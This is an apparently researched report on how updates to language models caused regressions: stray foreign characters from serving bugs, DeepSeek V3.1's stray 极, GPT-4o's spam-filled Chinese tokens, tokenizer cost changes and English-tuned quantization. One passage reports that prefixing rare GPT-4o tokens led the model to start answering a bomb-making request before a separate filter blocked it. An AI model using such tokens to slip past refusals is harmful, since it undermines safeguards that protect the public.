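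The two faults would probably look different to a user. The output corruption promoted a token that hardly belonged in the text. The top-k fault removed the most likely token, leaving the next most likely ones, and after an English sentence most of those are English too. Without " Paris", the model might continue with " located" or name the wrong city. The top-k fault would therefore probably cause weaker or wrong answers in the right language rather than Thai letters. Approximate top-k could return worse tokens than these, so stray characters can't be ruled out, but Anthropic doesn't report any from this fault.

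### Why Anthropic's tests missed the damage

Before releasing a change, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the new version by hand, and the company first deploys it to a small "canary" group. According to Anthropic, its evaluations did not capture the degradation users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

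Claude can recover after a wrong token because it computes new probabilities after every token. A test might check whether the reply to "What is 17 times 6?" contains 102. If the fault occurs once, Claude may write "The answer is สวัสดี 102", and the test will count the answer as correct, though a person would notice the Thai word at once. In code, one wrong token can stop a program from running, but a model that runs its own code can see the error message and fix the line.

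Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Their scores vary even when nothing is wrong, which can hide a fault that spoils a small share of answers. Three faults were producing different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random deterioration. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic didn't at first connect them with a routine change that had sent more requests to the wrong servers.

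Anthropic's privacy rules made the search harder. They limit how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protection is reasonable, but it means that an engineer who hears that Claude wrote a Thai word may not be allowed to look at the original answer. Sending the same prompt again may not reproduce the fault.

Some outsiders blamed the testing of the code itself. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", which run one small piece of code and compare the result with the right answer. Hearn pointed out that Anthropic's published test for the compiler error only printed its results, and that the company planned to rely even more on evaluations of the whole model.

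This criticism is fair for the top-k fault, because ordinary processors gave the right answer and a test could have compared against it. A unit test might still have missed the error, which depended heavily on batch size and surrounding operations. Anthropic has published too little about the output corruption to judge whether the criticism applies there, but a test run elsewhere can miss a wrong setting on live servers. Anthropic also plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, which addresses this gap.

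### What a test for unexpected characters can catch

After the output corruption, Anthropic added "detection tests for unexpected character outputs" to its deployment process. It has not published how the tests work, which languages they apply to or how many answers they check, so outsiders can only infer how much they cover.

The number of answers tested matters because the fault was intermittent. If it affected one answer in 1,000, a test with 500 answers would miss it about 61% of the time (0.999^500). With 3,000 answers, that would fall to about 5%. The test would also have to run on TPU servers with the same configuration as the live ones.

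More answers would not help if the wrong token is in the right script. A test that looks only at which writing system each character belongs to would give these results:

| Language of the answer | Wrong token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English | Thai | Caught |
| English | English | Missed |
| Thai | Thai | Missed |
| Thai | English | Caught only if the test forbids Latin letters, which Thai texts often contain in names and technical terms |
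| French | English or Spanish | Missed |

The test for unexpected characters detects a stray สวัสดี in an English answer about taxes. It misses the same word in a Thai answer, where the word makes just as little sense but every character is Thai. It would likewise miss the stray 极 from DeepSeek V3.1's output in a Chinese answer, though it would detect it in an English one.

Published detectors have the same limits. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) flag a word in a Latin-alphabet language only if it contains a character outside that alphabet's Unicode range, so an English word in a French sentence goes undetected. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese, they look for English words from a dictionary, so a Thai word in a Japanese sentence would go undetected. Thai is not among their 15 languages.

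Standard tools could identify the language of a whole line but not of a single word, and language models used to label single words scored only 79 to 86 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Marchisio and colleagues therefore kept to cases where a simple rule is seldom wrong.

A newer detector in *TLPO* (2026) marks a word as confused if any of its characters is outside the target language's script. The paper puts the chance of a missed case at practically zero, because Unicode assigns every character to a script. That is true for characters from a foreign script, but the detector doesn't catch wrong words written in the target script.

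A script check misses errors written in the correct script, as work on Urdu, which uses a form of the Arabic script, shows. For *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), Adeeba, Khan and colleagues had GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 write 93 stories in Urdu. An automatic check found Latin, Devanagari, Chinese and Cyrillic characters, some of them inside Urdu words. Native speakers found misspellings that the check had missed, such as مسئیبت for مصیبت ("calamity"), in which every letter is a valid Urdu letter. They also found that people in DeepSeek's stories sometimes switched to Punjabi, which in Pakistan uses largely the same letters. The study does not show a regression, since it did not compare versions before and after an update, but it does show that errors within one script are common enough to matter.

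Aident AI's *Claude Code Korean Text Corrupted?*, a software vendor's guide based on a user's bug report of August 2026, describes similar errors in Claude Sonnet 5, which wrote Korean as escape sequences when it passed text to other tools. As in GPT-4 Turbo's Chinese, some of the codes were wrong but valid, so words such as 점검 ("inspection") arrived as different Korean syllables. The user reportedly got damaged text in all 45 test runs in which the model wrote escape sequences. The cause differs from that of the 2025 fault, but a test for unexpected characters would not catch these errors either, because the wrong syllables are Korean.

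Anthropic does not report how the output corruption affected prompts in languages other than English. Its description does not limit the fault to English, so Thai and French users probably received improbable tokens too. Anthropic mentions two symptoms, foreign characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code, and both are easy to see. The fault may also have produced many wrong words in the right script that nobody connected to it.

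### OpenAI's fault of February 2024

A serving fault can also mix languages without producing characters from another script. On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving nonsensical answers. OpenAI's incident report, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), attributes this to an optimization that disturbed the step in which the model chooses the numbers that represent tokens. The inference kernels, small programs that carry out the model's calculations, gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations.

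As a result, OpenAI wrote, the model "chose slightly wrong numbers". Neighbouring numbers in a vocabulary don't necessarily stand for related words, so being off by one could turn " great" into something unrelated. OpenAI doesn't say whether it meant that the numbers themselves were slightly off or that the probabilities used to choose them were wrong.

Some users reported that ChatGPT was answering in "Spanglish", according to ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why*. The Independent reported Spanish words mixed with English, some Latin, and invented words that only looked foreign. One reply, printed in PopSci's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024), included "submarine-else que quesieras que dove in-toe", where "quesieras" is a misspelling of "quisieras", Spanish for "you would like".

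That phrase uses only Latin letters, so a check on script would have passed it. A program that identifies the language of whole lines might have caught it, but could also have labelled the line English because of the words around the Spanish phrase. OpenAI did not report how the fault affected people who wrote to ChatGPT in Spanish or any other language.

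## The character 极 in DeepSeek V3.1 output

DeepSeek V3.1 had a fault that looked similar to OpenAI's fault of February 2024 and the Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's English answers. Those earlier faults came from the systems that run the models, but DeepSeek's probably came from the model's weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released V3.1 on 21 August 2025 and published its weights, so anyone with enough hardware could run it (DeepSeek, 2025). Users soon found the character 极, Chinese for "extreme", in places where it made no sense, such as program code, file paths and ordinary prose.

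### What one extra character does

One programmer described the problem in *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a thread on the forum of Cursor, a code editor in which a language model can edit files directly. When the programmer had V3.1 add functions to an existing file, 极 often appeared in the file's path, which the programmer said made Cursor unusable.

A file path has to match exactly. If the model should write "src/parser.py" but writes "src/极parser.py", the path matches no file. If the model was trying to read the file, it gets an error message and can try again. If it was saving its work, the computer may create a new file under the wrong name. The original file then stays as it was, and a programmer who runs it will be running code without the model's changes.

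Inside a program, the result depends on where the character lands. These invented examples are in Python:

| Intended code | With a stray 极 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| limit = 100 | limit = 10极0 | Python rejects the whole file |
| print(total) | print(极total) | The program stops at this line, because no variable has that name |
| total = 0 | 极total = 0 | Python creates a second variable, and "total" keeps its old value |
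| name = "Anna" | name = "An极na" | The program runs with the wrong name |

Python allows Chinese characters in variable names, so the third line is valid code. Neither it nor the fourth line causes an error message, so the programmer may not notice until much later that the results are wrong.

Programmers were also more likely than most users to see the fault, because code files are often longer than chat answers. If the model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing a stray 极 at each token, a 200-token chat answer would contain at least one about 2% of the time, and a 5,000-token file about 39% of the time.

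In Chinese prose the character can pass unnoticed. 效果好 means "the effect is good", and 效果极好 means "the effect is extremely good". Both are normal sentences, so a reader can't tell whether the 极 is an error.

### The same character on other servers

The clearest first-hand report from outside DeepSeek's own servers concerns an earlier model, R1-0528, which DeepSeek released in May 2025. In *Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ*, alexchenyu described running a copy of it with the serving program vLLM, using English prompts that contained code or formatted text and were more than 50,000 tokens long. The model occasionally put 极 in the middle of its English output. A third party had compressed this copy by quantization, which may have caused the fault or made it worse.

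The evidence for V3.1 itself is less direct. On the model's Hugging Face page, where DeepSeek publishes the weights, a user called DingzhenPearl asked whether others had noticed the problem with 极 and "extreme", and six people marked their agreement. Another user complained of garbled output when the model made complicated calls to other software. People on that page often run the weights themselves, but these users may equally have been using DeepSeek's servers.

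The Cursor thread is a better clue. The programmer was using a version of the editor built on 22 September 2025, the day DeepSeek replaced V3.1 with a repaired model on its own servers. They wrote that the new model fixed the bug and that they hoped Cursor would adopt it. Cursor was therefore probably still getting the old V3.1 from another host, although the programmer didn't name one and may have been describing trouble from before the switch.

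If these reports describe one fault, DeepSeek's servers are unlikely to be the cause. Claude's Thai characters came from a wrong configuration on particular machines, which a company running the model on its own machines would have had no reason to reproduce. Hosts of a DeepSeek model use different hardware and often different software, but they all start from the weights and tokenizer that DeepSeek published. A bug in a widely used serving program could also affect several hosts, but it would have to make DeepSeek's models produce one Chinese character in particular, which seems far-fetched.

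The same model can still show a fault far more often on one host than on another. juvi21 (2025), in *DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus Non-reasoning Vendors (2025-09-27)*, compared about 2,000 requests to the repaired model on DeepSeek's own service with the same number on each of four other hosts. All 805 function calls the model made on DeepSeek's service had the required format, but 27 of the 964 it made on AtlasCloud did not. These errors have no known connection with 极.

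### Possible causes

DeepSeek has not confirmed any cause. Most of the explanations come from users, who could see the output but not the training data.

alexchenyu suspected that the quantized weights and the tokenizer no longer matched, so that the software printed 极 when the model had chosen another token, perhaps one for the letters "St". Other users suggested a related mix-up, between 极 and a token with a neighbouring number in the vocabulary. Software can certainly make such mistakes, as OpenAI's "slightly wrong numbers" of 2024 may illustrate. But if the numbers were all off by the same amount, every word would come out wrong, and alexchenyu saw only an occasional 极. The character also kept appearing after alexchenyu had made sure that the tokenizer files came from the same version.

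The model itself is also unlikely to confuse two tokens because their numbers are close. It learns a separate set of weights for each token and uses the token's number only to look them up. If the "extreme" in DingzhenPearl's question was a second stray word, and not just a translation of 极, then the model was inserting two tokens that share a meaning but no bytes, which a numbering error is unlikely to cause. 极 is also probably not one of the under-trained tokens that *Anomalous tokens in DeepSeek V3 and R1* looked for, because it is too common in Chinese.

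A second explanation is uncleaned training data. If some of the code or text that DeepSeek used for training had 极 in the wrong places, the model would have learned to put it there. This fits most of what users reported, since the same character would keep coming back, it would appear on every host, and new training could remove it. But nobody has produced the faulty data. A user on the model's Hugging Face page asked whether DeepSeek would release its post-training recipe, which would have shown where to look, but the company's notes on the repair give no such details.

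The third explanation, that V3.1 picked up the habit from the output of earlier models, is a special case of the second. Developers often have one model write examples for another to learn from, a method called distillation. If the first model sometimes writes a stray 极 and nobody removes it, the second model will learn it as part of a good answer. DeepSeek has used distillation before. In *DeepSeek V3*, Scrappy-Doo reposted the company's account of how V3, V3.1's predecessor, learned from a model in the R1 series.

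alexchenyu's report gives this explanation some support, because it puts the character in the output of an R1 model older than V3.1. But V3 came out in December 2024, five months before R1-0528, so it must have learned from a different R1 model, and DeepSeek has not said which models' output it used for V3.1. R1-0528 and V3.1 could also have picked up the habit separately from the same faulty data.

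Of the three explanations, some kind of faulty training data is the most plausible, mainly because it accounts for both the choice of character and its appearance on different servers. Counts of how often each version wrote 极 would make this easier to judge, but no one has made them. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek's hybrid reasoning model V3.1-Terminus delivers higher scores on tool-based agent tasks*, V3.1 had another 840 billion tokens of training, a new tokenizer and new prompt templates, so any of several changes could have mattered. If R1-0528 already had the same fault, though, the new tokenizer can't have been the origin. V3.1 may then have only made an old fault more frequent, which would still be a regression for people who had rarely or never seen the character before.

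### The repair in V3.1-Terminus

On 22 September 2025, a month after releasing V3.1, DeepSeek (2025) replaced it with V3.1-Terminus in its app, on its website and in its API. DeepSeek promised "fewer CN/EN mix-ups & no more random chars" in the announcement. In the model card, the description published with the weights, it claimed only to be "reducing" mixed Chinese and English text and "occasional abnormal characters".

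DeepSeek didn't name 极 in either text, but the "random chars" almost certainly include it. The programmer on Cursor's forum considered the bug fixed. DeepSeek gave no figures for how often the character appeared before or after the fix, so it isn't clear whether the fix removed the fault or only made it rarer.

The coding scores in the model card suggest why DeepSeek might not have noticed the fault in its own tests. V3.1 scored 74.8 on LiveCodeBench and 76.3 on Aider-Polyglot, while Terminus scored 74.9 and 76.1. If stray characters had been spoiling many of V3.1's programs, removing them should have raised both scores, unless something else in the update lowered them by about as much. The fault was therefore probably too rare to show up in these tests, even though a programmer working on long files might see it every day.

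Scores rose more on tests where the model used tools. SWE Verified, a test of repairing real software, went from 66.0 to 68.4, and Terminal-bench, in which the model types commands, went from 31.3 to 36.7. A wrong file path does more harm in such work, so the fix for 极 may have helped. But DeepSeek had also improved the agent that writes code, and the scores don't separate the two effects.

DeepSeek's API has since switched to V4-Pro-0813 and V4.1-Flash, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). Because the company published the weights of V3.1 and Terminus, outsiders could still give both models the same long coding tasks and count the stray characters. This isn't possible with the Claude and GPT models, whose weights Anthropic and OpenAI have not published.

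### English search improved and Chinese search slipped

The repair may have had a cost in Chinese. BrowseComp is a test in English that asks questions a model can answer only by searching the live web in several steps. BrowseComp-ZH is the Chinese counterpart. DeepSeek reported both in the model card:

| Test | V3.1 | V3.1-Terminus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 30.0 | 38.5 | +8.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 49.2 | 45.0 | −4.2 |

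The Decoder took these figures as a hint of a trade-off between English and Chinese web search. BrowseComp-ZH was the only Chinese test among the twelve in the model card, and the only one of the six tool-use tests where the score fell. DeepSeek nevertheless wrote that the update "maintains the model's original capabilities".

DeepSeek's card doesn't say how many questions the test has, how often the company ran it or how much the score varied between runs, so the card alone can't establish whether the 4.2-point drop is a real loss. If the test had 300 questions and each version took it once, the drop would be a net loss of about 13 right answers. It would be much stronger evidence of a real decline if the new version had lost 20 right answers and gained 7 than if it had lost 43 and gained 30.

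If the two versions were equally good, each changed answer would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. This gives the probability of an imbalance at least as large as the one observed:

| Questions in the test | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 43 | 30 | about 16% |
| 300 | 20 | 7 | about 2% |
| 900 | 129 | 90 | about 1% |

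A drop of this size could easily be noise on a small test where many answers change, but is unlikely to be noise on a large one. Because the test used the live web, several questions could also have failed together for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a Chinese site being down or a search engine changing its ranking between the two runs. The coin-toss calculation treats every question as independent, so it makes the result look more certain than it is.

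Even a real drop would not prove that the new weights were worse at Chinese, because DeepSeek changed the search agent's prompt template and tools in the same release. The new tools may have suited English websites better, or the new template may have led the model to search in English more often. In either case, the update would give worse answers to people who search in Chinese.

To find the cause, DeepSeek could have run the old and new weights with both the old and the new search tools, several times each. If the Chinese score fell only with the new tools, the company could have kept the repaired weights and corrected the tools. Because each version has only one published score, a regression in Chinese search is possible but unproven. The English gain is twice as large as the Chinese drop and harder to attribute to chance, but it too may result as much from the new tools as from the new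 weights.

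## Replacing the tokenizer

DeepSeek V3.1 had both a new tokenizer and new training, which is one reason the origin of the stray 极 is hard to settle. Developers usually have to change the two together, because each token has its own weights and a new vocabulary requires at least some retraining. A comparison of the old and new versions therefore shows the combined effects of both changes. Token counts depend only on the tokenizer, so anyone with both tokenizers can compare them on the same text without running a model.

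### How merging divides a vocabulary between languages

Byte-pair encoding always merges the most frequent pair of neighbours next, so languages compete for places in the vocabulary. An invented sample contains "the" ten times, "then" four times and the Russian word да ("yes") three times. UTF-8 encodes да as the four bytes D0 B4 D0 B0. The vocabulary has room for only three merges, and ties go to the pair that comes first in the word. The right-hand column shows the result if the sample contains да 20 times instead.

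| Merge | да occurs 3 times | да occurs 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h (14 times) | D0 + B4, which makes д (20 times) |
| 2 | th + e (14 times) | д + D0 (20 times) |
| 3 | the + n (4 times) | дD0 + B0, which makes да (20 times) |
| Tokens in "the", "then" and да | 1, 1 and 4 | 3, 4 and 1 |

To encode a new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the same order. It would split "thy" into "th" and "y" with the first vocabulary, and into three letters with the second.

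Real vocabularies have room for many thousands of merges, but the competition is the same. A language that makes up a small part of the sample gets few merges, so its words stay split into small pieces. Some scripts also need merges just to form single letters. An English letter starts as one token, while a Cyrillic letter takes one merge to become a token and a Devanagari letter takes two.

### From GPT-4's tokenizer to GPT-4o's

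OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a new tokenizer. The vocabulary grew from 100,256 to 199,997 tokens, according to Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Problematic Tokens*, so OpenAI could add tokens for other languages without taking many away from English. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives the number of tokens in a short greeting in 20 languages, including these:

| Language | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer | Multiple of the English count, old and new |
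|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 5.9 → 1.9 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 5.4 → 1.4 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3 → 1.3 |
| Arabic | 53 | 26 | 2.0 → 1.1 |
| Korean | 45 | 27 | 1.7 → 1.1 |
| Russian | 39 | 23 | 1.4 → 1.0 |
| Chinese | 34 | 24 | 1.3 → 1.0 |
| French | 31 | 28 | 1.1 → 1.2 |
| English | 27 | 24 | 1 → 1 |

OpenAI also halved the price per token compared with GPT-4 Turbo. Together, the new tokenizer and the lower token price cut the price of the Gujarati greeting by a factor of almost nine and the English one by a factor of just over two. The tokenizer accounts for a factor of 4.4 in Gujarati and 1.1 in English.

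Longer texts give results similar to the greeting's. *The Invisible Upgrade*, a post in the personal newsletter aipmguru, reports that a Gujarati paragraph of 691 characters went from 1,153 tokens with GPT-4 to 260 with OpenAI's newer models, again a factor of 4.4. In Microsoft's comparison of Indian languages, the average token count for Malayalam fell from 4,775 to 957. The count for Kashmiri fell by only 37.7%, and the count for Manipuri did not fall at all. Microsoft suggested that features of the languages or the coverage of the training data might explain the difference. If the tokenizer's sample contained hardly any Manipuri, merging would have left the Manipuri count unchanged.

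### Spam among the Chinese tokens

The day after the release, Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens in the new vocabulary. Only three were phrases people would use in everyday conversation. The rest came from gambling or pornography, and the longest was an advertisement for free Japanese pornographic videos. AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), a copy of an MIT Technology Review report, describes the discovery. The previous tokenizer did not have this problem, according to Zhengyang Geng, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. Its longest Chinese tokens were ordinary terms such as "life cycles".

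Merging can turn a whole advertisement into one token. OpenAI's tokenizers split text at spaces before merging, so an English token seldom extends beyond one word. Chinese has no spaces between words, so merging can continue through an entire slogan if it appears on enough pages. Spammers insert such slogans into content farms, and sometimes into legitimate websites, so that search engines will index them. The name of one pornographic site appeared in at least five of GPT-4o's tokens.

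The researchers quoted in the AI Incident Database suspected OpenAI had not cleaned the Chinese sample properly. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions. Deedy Das, an investor who had worked on Google Search, looked at the longest Hindi and Bengali tokens and found nothing similar. Those tokens were mostly words from the news, such as "Pakistan" and "university". He thought websites in those languages attracted less spam. One user reported Korean tokens with the same kind of content as the Chinese ones.

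An embarrassing token does harm only if it appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn what it means. Researchers call such a token under-trained. A token's weights start out as more or less random numbers, and training adjusts them as the token appears in text. The best-known example of an under-trained token is SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username that had its own token in earlier GPT models and caused bizarre answers. Developers seldom identify such tokens, according to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026).

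Under-trained tokens arise when the tokenizer and the model are trained on different text. Sander Land, an engineer at the AI company Cohere, told the magazine that developers usually build the tokenizer early and then keep cleaning the model's training text for months. If they remove spam from that text, the spam tokens remain in the vocabulary but hardly ever appear in the training text. Land recommended using the same filters for the tokenizer's text and the model's.

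### How GPT-4o handled the long tokens

Yang and colleagues tested 166 Chinese phrases that are single tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary: 20 of each length from two to nine characters, four of ten characters and two of eleven. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write a sentence using each phrase, once given the phrase whole and once given it split into shorter words by a program called jieba. Human raters who did not know which model had written a sentence scored it from 0 (unrelated to the phrase) to 5 (correct and using the phrase properly).

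| Result | GPT-4, whole phrase | GPT-4, split phrase | GPT-4o, whole phrase | GPT-4o, split phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase appears in the sentence | 81% | 91% | 45% | 84% |
| Score of 5 | 76% | 75% | 42% | 74% |
| Score of 0 | 2% | 1% | 35% | 1% |

GPT-4 could handle the long Chinese phrases because its older vocabulary splits most of them into familiar pieces. GPT-4o did about as well on short tokens but worse on those of about six characters or more. The update made results worse for these long phrases, even though it encoded Chinese text in fewer tokens in general and OpenAI reported better results in languages other than English.

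The sample contains as many nine-character tokens as two-character ones, while ordinary writing consists mostly of short words, so the figures do not mean that GPT-4o fails on a third of Chinese text.

One of the phrases was 微信公众号天天中彩票, which means roughly "WeChat official account: win the lottery every day". WeChat is a Chinese messaging app. The failure probably happened like this:

1. The slogan appeared so often in the tokenizer's sample that merging turned it into a single token, number 181081.
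2. It was much rarer in the text that GPT-4o learned from, so training hardly adjusted the weights of that token.
3. When the researchers sent the slogan, the tokenizer replaced all ten characters with one number. GPT-4o did not receive the tokens for 微信 ("WeChat") and 彩票 ("lottery"), which are common words.
4. GPT-4o wrote a sentence about learning new vocabulary to express oneself better. It got a score of 0.
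5. The researchers then sent the slogan in six pieces, 微信, 公众, 号, 天天, 中 and 彩票. GPT-4o replied with the complete slogan and got a 3.

The first two steps are inferred, because OpenAI has published neither set of text. The third is also in some doubt, because Yang and colleagues removed a space from the beginning of the token, and without it the tokenizer may have split the slogan into two or more long pieces. When asked what the slogan meant, GPT-4o explained a different phrase about faking transactions on WeChat. It had evidently learned the connection with WeChat, either from one of the long pieces or from the little training the token had received.

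Repeating a question would not reliably have exposed the error. GPT-4o explained and translated each phrase five times at temperature zero. GPT-4, which judged the answers, rated 51% of the explanations correct but 69% consistent, so some of the wrong explanations must have been the same every time.

A safety test could even have favoured the failures. When GPT-4 ranked the four sentences for each phrase by privacy and security, the sentence GPT-4o wrote from the whole phrase came first 60% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that these sentences looked harmless because GPT-4o had missed the references to gambling and pornography.

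The tokens may also have created a safety problem. Geng told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4o would start to follow a request for bomb-making instructions if he first used some of the rare tokens. A separate safety mechanism blocked the answer shortly before it was complete. He did not publish these tests, so others cannot check how often the method worked.

OpenAI seems to have kept the vocabulary. The Gujarati paragraph in aipmguru's newsletter splits into the same 260 tokens with o1, o3 and the GPT-5 models. Later models may still have learned the long phrases better, since further training can adjust a token's weights without changing the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues finished their experiments in August 2024, before OpenAI released any of those models.

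### Claude Opus 4.7 and longer English

By contrast, a replacement in April 2026 can increase token counts. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the new model's updated tokenizer "improves how the model processes text", but the same input can take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the type of content. Anthropic left the price at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The announcement has no figures by language.

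The blog post *opus 4.7* (2026) compares the tokenizers of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in 53 languages. Token counts for Russian, Arabic, Hebrew, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean did not change. English prose took 31% more tokens in Opus 4.7 and program code 22% more, and no language took fewer. The blogger concluded that Anthropic had removed long English tokens, perhaps to make room for images or to make the model smaller. Anthropic has not confirmed this. Long tokens are also the most likely to be rare, so removing them could leave fewer under-trained tokens.

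Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens in English on Opus 4.6 and its Russian translation has 20,000. These counts are invented, and so is the writing speed of 50 tokens per second. The price comes from Anthropic, the 31% increase for English from the blogger, and the limit of 1,000,000 input tokens from Google Cloud's figure for Opus 4.7. For simplicity, the example uses the same limit and speed for both versions.

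| | English, Opus 4.6 | English, Opus 4.7 | Russian, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10,000 | 13,100 | 20,000 |
| Price to read the text | $0.05 | $0.066 | $0.10 |
| Price to write the text | $0.25 | $0.33 | $0.50 |
| Time to write the text | 200 seconds | 262 seconds | 400 seconds |
| Copies that fit within the limit | 100 | 76 | 50 |

The Russian text used to cost twice as much as the English one and now costs about 1.5 times as much, but only because the English text became more expensive. A developer who tracked only the ratio between languages would record an improvement, even though the Russian user pays the same as before. The reverse happened with French in GPT-4o's tokenizer, where the token count fell but its ratio to English rose slightly.

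English text also took more tokens in other measurements, but the size of the increase varied. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* reports that developer Abhishek Ray found an average of 1.325 times as many tokens in material from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and 1.47 times as many in technical documentation. Ray found a larger increase for code than for prose, while the blogger found the opposite, possibly because they used different texts.

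A customer's bill can rise by less than the token count. *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, found 32 to 45% more tokens in the company's traffic but reported that caching absorbed most of the increase. Caching lets a customer reuse a prompt that the model has already processed, at a lower price. The figures come from the requests customers sent, so they don't compare the same text on both versions.

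Token counts can differ between models for reasons other than the tokenizer. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, first found that an image took about three times as many tokens on Opus 4.7 as on Opus 4.6. This was because Opus 4.7 accepts images at a higher resolution. A smaller image took 314 tokens on Opus 4.7 and 310 on Opus 4.6.

### Separating the tokenizer from the new weights

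If the price per token and the context limit stay the same, the price of processing a text and the share of the context window it uses depend only on its token count. The effect on speed is less certain because a different model may take more or less time per token. A larger vocabulary alone adds some computation because the model has more probabilities to calculate.

It is much harder to tell how a new tokenizer affects the quality of the answers. GPT-4o also had new weights and was trained on sound and images as well as text, so the tokenizer may have contributed little to the better results OpenAI reported outside English. Das thought the tokenizer mainly affected cost. Opus 4.7 also differs from Opus 4.6 in more than its tokenizer, and Anthropic has not published a comparison that would test its claim about better processing.

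The experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the tokenizer's effect because it compares whole and split phrases within GPT-4o, which keeps the weights the same. GPT-4 and GPT-4o differ in their weights as well as their tokenizers. Splitting could have made the task easier, since the separators show where each word ends. But when GPT-4 received the same split prompts, its share of top scores stayed at about 75%, while GPT-4o's rose from 42% to 74%. The long tokens are therefore the most likely cause of GPT-4o's lower scores on whole phrases. A model trained on more text containing the same tokens might have handled them well.

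With an open-weight model, a researcher could remove the remaining doubt by running the same prompt twice, with the same characters encoded once as one long token and once as several short ones.

Comparing existing models does not isolate the tokenizer's effect on test scores, because the models also differ in size, training text and developer. *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026) measured 24 tokenizers in 15 languages and looked for correlations with those scores. The old GPT-2 tokenizer needed 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, while newer ones such as Qwen2.5's needed less than four times as many. None of the tokenizer measures predicted scores in English.

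A direct test would train two models in the same way on text from the same corpus, with different tokenizers, and compare their scores in each language. But the test can hold either the number of tokens or the amount of text equal, not both. If both models train on the same number of tokens, the one whose tokenizer encodes Hindi in fewer tokens will train on more Hindi text, and it may do better for that reason alone. If both train on the same text, that model will take fewer training steps.

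## Quantization tuned on English text

Quantization is easier to study than a new tokenizer because a researcher can compress an open model and compare it with the original, which has the same vocabulary and training. Companies and private users compress models mainly to save memory. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, takes 131.4 GB at 16 bits per weight and 37.6 GB in a common 4-bit format, according to Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*.

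### Rounding the weights

The simplest method divides each weight by a step size and stores the result, rounded to the nearest whole number. With N bits, the stored numbers range from −(2^(N−1) − 1) to 2^(N−1) − 1, so four bits allow −7 to 7. The step size is the largest absolute value among the weights, divided by 2^(N−1) − 1. To run the model, the software multiplies each stored number by the step size.

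Suppose four weights are 0.70, −0.32, 0.14 and 0.04. At four bits the step size is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. The software stores 7, −3, 1 and 0, and reads them back as 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.

| Original weight | After 8 bits | After 4 bits | After 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.32 | −0.320 | −0.30 | −0.23 |
| 0.14 | 0.138 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 |

One large weight makes the rounding coarser for all the others. If the first weight were 7.0, the 4-bit step size would be 1.0 and the other three weights would round to 0, so developers often divide the weights into groups of 128 and give each group its own step size.

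### How the calibration text affects the rounding

Each weight in the model multiplies an input, a number that depends on the text, and the model adds up the products. An error of 0.04 in a weight changes the sum by 0.4 if the input is 10, and not at all if the input is 0. A method called GPTQ therefore runs sample text, the calibration set, through the model to see which inputs occur. It then rounds the weights in order, adjusting those not yet rounded to make up for the error so far.

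In an invented example, two weights are 0.14 and 0.34, and the step size is 0.1. Their inputs are both 1 for English text, but 0 and 1 for Hindi text.

1. GPTQ rounds 0.14 to 0.1, which makes the sum for English 0.04 too low.
2. Since the two inputs are always equal in the English sample, adding 0.04 to the second weight cancels the error. The second weight becomes 0.38.
3. GPTQ rounds 0.38 to 0.4. Plain rounding would have turned 0.34 into 0.3.

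| Text | Original sum | Plain rounding | GPTQ with English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.48 | 0.40 (error 0.08) | 0.50 (error 0.02) |
| Hindi | 0.34 | 0.30 (error 0.04) | 0.40 (error 0.06) |

The adjustment helps English and harms Hindi. With Hindi calibration text, GPTQ would have left the second weight at 0.34, because the first input is always 0 in that text and its weight has no effect on the output.

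GPTQ computes the adjustments for a real layer from the matrix 2XXᵀ + λI (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026, *Calibrating Beyond English*). X contains the inputs from the calibration text, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. XXᵀ records which inputs tend to be large together, so it depends on the language of the text.

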